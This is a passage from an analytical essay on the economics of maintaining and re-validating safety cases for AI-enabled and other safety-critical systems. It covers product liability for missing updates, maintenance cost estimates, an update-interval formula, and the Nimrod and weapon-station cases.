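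The implant's users depended on its maker as users of an autonomous system do, although the implant was not autonomous because it did not choose its own actions. They could not replace the software themselves, and no other company had the parts or the knowledge to take over. A longer legal support period would have helped only if the company had kept enough money to provide the support. A requirement to deposit the designs and software with a third party, or to set aside money for repairs, would have protected patients better.

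In California, manufacturers of privately owned self-driving cars must tell buyers that the car can be used autonomously only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. If the company gives up its permit, the owner should expect to lose the self-driving function. The UN rules require a way to switch the system off remotely and keep it off until someone restores the authorisation. Switching off self-driving in an unsupported car is safe as long as the car has a steering wheel or the owner has another way to travel, but a patient who depends on an implant has no such alternative.

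#### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided the cause was within its control.

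The directive lets people claim compensation when a missing update causes them injury or, in some cases, damages their property or data. It does not itself require anyone to publish updates. A manufacturer is not responsible if it offered the update and the owner failed to install it.

Suppose a supplier sells a robot in January 2027 and promises five years of support. In 2034, two years after support ended, the robot hits a person because of a fault the supplier knew about and never fixed. The injured person normally has ten years from the date the robot went on the market, so a claim is possible until January 2037. The supplier could argue that it no longer controlled the robot, but the directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates, and a company that chose to stop supplying them may still have had that ability. No court has decided such a case, because the directive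 does not apply until next week.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year liability period, and anyone who makes one outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The robots' operator might take on this liability without realising it if it retrained the detector on its own recordings. A supplier might hesitate to make a large update because doing so would extend its liability, but it can also be liable for leaving out a necessary safety update.

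None of this helps a person whose claim is against a company that cannot pay. California requires a company to prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, before it can offer a commercial service. If a similar requirement lasted as long as people used the product, it would have to cover the years after the company stopped selling it, when the product would bring in no new income to pay for the insurance.

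## What maintenance costs and what underfunding does

A supplier can underfund maintenance long before it goes out of business. Every year it decides how closely to monitor its systems, how often to update them and how thoroughly to test each update. It can usually cut back on any of these for a while before anyone outside the company notices.

### Where the money goes

After release, the delivery robot's supplier pays for six kinds of work. Some of it costs more as the fleet grows, and some as the supplier issues more updates.

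| Work | What raises the cost |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring | More robots, because each one sends data and triggers alarms that someone has to explain |
| Labelling | More updates and more districts. Checking a claim takes about as many labelled encounters for 50 robots as for 5,000 |
| Retraining | More updates |
| Re-validation | More updates, and more thorough tests of each one |
| Documentation | More updates, because engineers have to analyse each one and revise the safety case and the list of known limitations |
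| Rollout | More robots and more updates, if a technician has to visit each robot. Over a network, the main cost is watching the first robots that run the new release |

Suppose a supplier issues six updates a year, monitoring costs $500 per robot a year, and all other maintenance costs $32,000 per update. With 100 robots, the supplier spends $242,000 a year, or $2,420 per robot. With 1,000 robots, it spends $692,000, or $692 per robot. Halving the number of updates would save $960 per robot in the small fleet but only $96 in the large one. Suppliers are therefore most tempted to skip updates when a system has few units in use.

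Many organisations could not fill in such a table. DASA-CE, an office that analyses costs for the US Army, asked 190 programmes what they spent on software maintenance and reported the results in *Using Army Software Sustainment Cost Estimating Results* (2018). Sixteen could not give even a planned total. Sixty had no figure for certification, the category closest to re-validation, and 112 had none for managing software licences. Certification costs rose in the later years of the data because the Army was moving to a new process that generally takes more effort. So re-validation can become more expensive even if the software stays the same.

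The work per change also varied enormously, from 2 hours to 11,136 across 223 releases. Part of the variation may come from how many changes a release contains. Judy, Doswell and colleagues, in *Estimating System Software Sustainment Costs*, fitted a formula to earlier Army data:

hours = 940 × n^0.52

Here n is the number of changes in a release. Four times as many changes take about twice as many hours, so one release with four fixes needs about half the work of four releases with one fix each. The formula is based on only 13 data points from one type of software, but the pattern is plausible, since every release needs its own planning, testing and paperwork. This pattern gives a supplier a financial reason to hold back a finished fix until others are ready to release with it.

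### The claim that 70% of the cost comes after release

Managers often budget for maintenance using the rule of thumb that about 70% of software's lifetime cost falls after release. Judy and colleagues write that the share may be "as much as 70%" for American defence software. They cite *Investigation into the Ratio of Operating and Support Costs to Life-Cycle Costs* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2014), which studied 37 Air Force and Navy weapon programmes rather than software and found that operating and support averaged 55% of life-cycle costs.

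The claim that 70% of a weapon system's cost comes after purchase is doubtful. Even a correct figure would reveal little about software, because the later costs of a ship or an aircraft include fuel, crews and spare parts. According to a study by Jones and colleagues, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Ratio of sustainment to acquisition costs* (2020), the 70% figure came from a mixture of official estimates and had circulated for more than 35 years. Jones and colleagues got 55% when they used records of actual spending. The share varied so much between programmes that they advise against using any single ratio.

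GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) still gives the old figure of "approximately 70 percent". It also shows why such ratios are unstable. Of 36 weapon systems that the Department of Defense reviewed, 14 had critical growth in their expected support costs, often because the armed forces had decided to keep them longer.

Maintenance estimates for civilian software have a separate history. *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978) mentions existing "rough estimates" that put maintenance's share as high as 75–80%. Lientz and Swanson later surveyed 487 organisations in a larger study. *Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1979) reports that the study found 49% of software effort went on maintenance, 43% on development and 8% on other work.

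These numbers show how departments divided their effort at the time of the survey and do not track any program over its lifetime. Teachers and authors nevertheless restated them as shares of lifetime cost: "at least 50%" in *Total life cycle cost* and "roughly 60%" in *Software evolution is costly*, both from the University of Washington, and 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%, in O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule*. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists figures from over 50% to over 90%. Some are shares of staff time, some of a department's budget and some of all software costs, so they can't be averaged or compared.

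Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) gives a lower estimate based on actual cost data. It combined two datasets on IBM mainframe software and estimated that maintenance costs 0.81 times as much as development on average, or about 45% of the lifetime cost. It suggests that other figures are higher because people tend to look at the programs that survived.

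For example, a company writes ten programs a year, each costing $100,000 to write and $20,000 a year to maintain. It drops nine after a year and runs the tenth for 20 years. Each year's ten programs cost $1 million to write and $580,000 to maintain over their lives, so 37% of the money goes on maintenance. But at any moment the company has 29 programs in use, and 20 of those will each cost four times as much to maintain as to write. Anyone who studied only the programs in use would conclude that most of the money goes on maintenance.

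One weakness of the IBM estimate is that it assumes a program costs the same to maintain every year. An average that includes abandoned programs will also probably be too low for a robotaxi that stays in service for a decade.

It is also unclear what "maintenance" covers in these figures. In the survey Boehm reports, 42% of maintenance effort went on improvements for users, which many people would call new development. In the 1978 study, only 17.4% went on correcting faults. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, examined changes to three programs, including the Linux kernel, and found that more than half were corrections. They counted changes, while the survey asked about effort, but they argue that converting one to the other would widen the gap. The survey relied on managers' estimates, and only about half the managers thought their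 data was reasonably accurate.

None of these figures shows the cost of re-validation separately. For a system that gets a new release every few weeks, the boundary between development and maintenance is "somewhat artificial", as Judy and colleagues put it. They report that the Army had generally budgeted for software maintenance as a percentage of the purchase price, which produced inaccurate estimates. A supplier will learn more about its maintenance costs by listing the tasks and pricing each one.

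### Pricing the tasks for a target-recognition model

Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, did this for an imaginary US Army system that recognises threats in images from a tank or drone. The two Army officers add up the cost as

cost = Σₘ Σᵢ [ rate(m, i) × Σₜ hours(m, i, t) ]

For each model m and task i, the formula multiplies the hourly rate by the total hours the task takes across all events t (such as training exercises) in the period. It then adds up the results.

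Their example has one detection model and one kind of image. Each year a brigade goes to a large training centre once and holds one or two exercises of its own. The landscape at the centre differs from the one at home, so the brigade has to collect new images and retrain the model. The costs in the table are their estimated hours multiplied by their contractor rates.

| Task | At home | At the training centre |
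| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining the model | 32 h × $60 = $1,920 | 40 h × $80 = $3,200 |
| Collecting and labelling data | 120 h × $40 = $4,800 | 320 h × $75 = $24,000 |
| Monitoring the data | 80 h × $60 = $4,800 | 160 h × $80 = $12,800 |
| Monitoring the model | 80 h × $60 = $4,800 | 160 h × $80 = $12,800 |
| Yearly renewal and certification | 180 h × $120 = $21,600 | |

Retraining is the cheapest task in both columns. At the training centre it accounts for 6% of the $52,800 bill, and most of the rest pays people to label images and monitor the system.

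Cruickshank and Kohtz then estimate the cost for nine armoured brigades over 20 years. If contractors do everything, the total is about $30.2 million. If soldiers do the monitoring, the retraining and much of the labelling, while contractors keep the yearly renewal and certification, the total is about $11.6 million lower.

All the inputs are estimates. Cruickshank and Kohtz write that the hours are "not meant to be definitive" and that the figure of 180 could "vary wildly" because nobody had yet done all those tasks together for such a system. The totals also depend on inflation and on how often each task recurs. At the table's figures, a year with one training-centre visit and two exercises costs $107,040 per brigade. For nine brigades over 20 years, with a gradual start and finish, that comes to roughly $18 million before inflation, so the published total is presumably based on more work.

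The saving from using soldiers is even less certain. The estimate counts them at their hourly salary plus $4 or $5 for training, which leaves out the value of the other work a captain would have done. It also assumes that soldiers can retrain the model as well as contractors. Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023), in *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, give a better reason for the mixed approach: a unit may move between landscapes several times in one operation and need a retrained model each time. But the Army can do this retraining itself only if it has negotiated the necessary rights to the model and data.

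#### The missing re-validation

The 32 hours cover retraining the model and redeploying it. The estimate includes certification only once a year, although every retraining produces a new release and invalidates the old detection results. Adding the full $21,600 for certification to each retraining would raise its cost about twelvefold, from $1,920 to $23,520.

That figure is a high-end example, because the yearly work also includes moving to a newer model and teaching people how to monitor it. If a narrower re-validation took 40 hours at the same senior rate, each retraining would cost $6,720, and four a year would cost $26,880 instead of $7,680. An Army office that had budgeted $7,680 would have to find another $19,200 or skip the tests.

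In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the planning documents for the US Department of Defense's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance. Planners could therefore complete every required document without budgeting for either.

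### How often to update

A supplier that knows what an update costs can calculate how often to issue one. Suppose the delivery robots suit their surroundings perfectly just after an update and then slowly become outdated. The weekly losses from this, such as stranded robots, refunds and minor collisions, start at zero and rise by *a* dollars each week, reaching *a* × *t* dollars a week after *t* weeks.

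If the supplier updates every T weeks, the losses between two updates add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one update, C, and dividing by T gives the average cost per week:

C/T + aT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/a)

With a = $1,000 and C = $8,000, the best interval is four weeks. The supplier then spends $2,000 a week on updates and loses another $2,000 a week to staleness. If C rises to $32,000, the best interval is eight weeks and both amounts double. The average time since the last update also doubles, from two weeks to four. So even without mistakes or neglect, a supplier will run older software when updates cost more.

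Updating at half or double the interval the formula gives raises the average cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of C and a are good enough.

Who bears the losses matters more. If pedestrians and the city bear three quarters of them, a supplier that counts only its own losses will use a = $250. With C at $32,000, it will update every 16 weeks instead of every eight. Shifting three quarters of the harm to other people lengthens the interval as much as quadrupling the cost of an update would. This is an economic reason for the liability rules on missing updates.

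#### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the regressions that updates cause. If the new faults in an average update do R dollars of harm, the update's full cost is C + R. An $8,000 update that does $24,000 of harm on average therefore has the same best interval as a harmless $32,000 update. If a supplier saves $24,000 on testing but causes $24,000 of additional harm as a result, there is no overall saving, though the supplier still saves money if other people bear the harm.

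The formula also assumes that losses grow steadily, which is often untrue. A supplier with good monitoring can use the calculated interval as a starting point for its budget and decide when to update based on the monitoring data.

A fault that could kill someone calls for an immediate restriction or hotfix, whatever date the formula gives for the next update.

### Does expensive re-validation make systems less safe?

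The formula suggests an argument from cost to safety, which runs as follows.

1. The system's surroundings, its use and what people know about its hazards keep changing, so gaps keep opening between the system and its safety case.
2. To close a gap and keep the full service running, the supplier needs fresh evidence, often about a changed system.
3. The more that evidence costs, the less often the supplier will pay for it.
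4. Expensive re-validation therefore keeps systems outside their safety case for longer.

Plenty of evidence shows that new gaps keep appearing, from flooded roads to language models that change while keeping the same name. A supplier can also close a gap by restricting the system's operation, but slow and expensive re-validation gives the supplier more reason to lift the restriction early.

The claim about spending is the weakest part. It holds for a supplier that minimises its costs, but a law or an important customer can require the tests regardless of price. A rich company may care far more about avoiding a scandal than about saving $32,000. Sometimes the delay comes from testing that takes weeks, and more money wouldn't shorten it much. A supplier that finds re-validation too expensive might also issue just as many updates and test them less. Its systems would still no longer be covered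 by their safety case, but the cause would be untested changes rather than missing updates.

Cheaper re-validation makes a system safer only when engineers get the same evidence with less work, for example by labelling only the cases on which two releases disagree. A test can also cost less because they collect less evidence, so a low cost may mean that the re-validation is weak.

Suppose one update in five contains a serious new fault that would do H dollars of harm if it reached the robots. Thorough tests cost $32,000 and catch 90% of these faults, while quick tests cost $8,000 and catch half. The expected cost per update is then $32,000 + 0.02H with thorough tests and $8,000 + 0.10H with quick ones. Quick tests are the better choice if H is below $300,000, so they would be reasonable for a fault that scratches parked cars but not for one that could kill a child.

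Weak tests, like weak monitoring, distort the record, which can show robots staying within their safety case while they become more dangerous.

Two military cases show how organisations behave when maintenance needs money and attention. A crew flew the Nimrod aircraft and a gunner operates the weapon station, so neither system is autonomous and the cases can't show how neglect affects trained models.

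#### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear industry engineers, explains that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. He had earlier led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

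The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

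The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the fire. The long record was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft flew for some of those years before it had all three flaws. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

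The Nimrod example mostly supports the objection that passing a check proves little if the check is weak. On paper, the aircraft had a completed safety case from March 2005, 18 months before the fire. The ministry paid £400,000 for this document, which gave false reassurance. A larger budget might not have helped people who already believed the aircraft was safe.

The argument from cost also has some support, though through a different mechanism. The Independent's *MoD cost-cutting blamed for Nimrod deaths* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that financial pressures and cuts after a 1998 defence review led to constant reorganisation and a "dilution of the airworthiness regime". On this account, the problem was that cuts weakened the organisation that should have recognised a bad safety case, not that evidence was too expensive to produce.

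*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, from a website critical of the inquiry, disputes the timing. It claims that the failings dated from the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of this. The site defends officers he blamed, so its account needs independent support. If it is right, the 1998 cuts may have worsened the decline but can't have started it.

#### The weapon station update

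The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station lets a gunner inside a vehicle operate a gun mounted on the outside. Travel locks hold the mount still during transport. If the crew forgets to release them before switching the station on, the station can damage its own housing. The Army developed a software update that gently turns the mount at start-up and warns the gunner if it meets resistance.

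According to GAO, the Army planned to release the update in February 2023 and expected units to install it within 90 days. It released the update in August 2024 and gave units 120 days. By May 2025, about 37% of the stations had reported installing it, and in July the share was still below half. The Army had estimated that full installation would save up to $7.7 million a year, so the 18-month delay before release alone may have cost about $11.6 million.

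Officials told GAO that there may have been too few people to install the software and too little money to ship the discs. But they also described problems that more money would not have solved. The tracking system could not send reminders, and reserve units rarely used their stations. The officials who issued the instruction had no authority to enforce it, and the Army began tracking installations only after GAO asked about them.

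In this case the update was finished, and for the last year the obstacle was rollout, not the expense of fresh evidence, which is the cause of delay in the argument from cost. Rollout must have cost far less than the damage it would prevent. A small shortage in one part of a maintenance budget can therefore waste the money already spent on the rest. If this had been an essential safety fix for delivery robots, more than half the fleet would have been running a release that the safety case no longer covered.

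GAO found the delay while checking a plan that the Army had to write under a law on rising support costs. In December 2025 Congress removed the requirement to report that cost growth, so similar delays may now be harder to detect.

### Whether automation lowers the cost

Automation reduces the cost of some tasks, such as choosing which test cases to label or tracing which claims a change might affect. But we can't infer from these savings how much automation reduces the total cost of keeping a safety case up to date.

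A later post on Shape of Code argues that AI coding agents have removed the cost of implementing a change. This is one commentator's opinion, and even if it is right, the effect on safety may be modest. Suppose a $32,000 update consists of $10,000 to make the change and $22,000 to re-validate it. If AI cuts the $10,000 to $500, the best interval between updates falls only from 8 weeks to 6.7. Cutting the re-validation cost by three quarters instead would shorten the interval to 5.6 weeks, and doing both would shorten it to about 3.5.

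Cheaper coding also encourages people to make more changes, and each change needs testing. A supplier that doubles its releases and cuts the cost of testing each one by a third will spend a third more on testing in total. If its testing budget stays the same, engineers will have to examine each release less closely.

AI can also write the tests and the safety argument, which could save much more money. The danger is that a supplier could now produce, in an afternoon, a long and expensive-looking document that nobody has seriously tried to refute, like the one the Nimrod inquiry found.

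Before relying on an AI reviewer, a supplier can compare it with a team of engineers on old releases, for example 50 with faults that engineers eventually found and 50 that turned out to be sound. The AI and the engineers should see only the evidence available before each release. If the AI finds 30 of the faulty releases at $100 each and the engineers find 40 at $5,000 each, the supplier knows how much money it would save by using the AI and how many more faulty releases it would let through. The old releases must not appear in the AI's training data, and the result applies only to the kinds of fault that someone eventually noticed.
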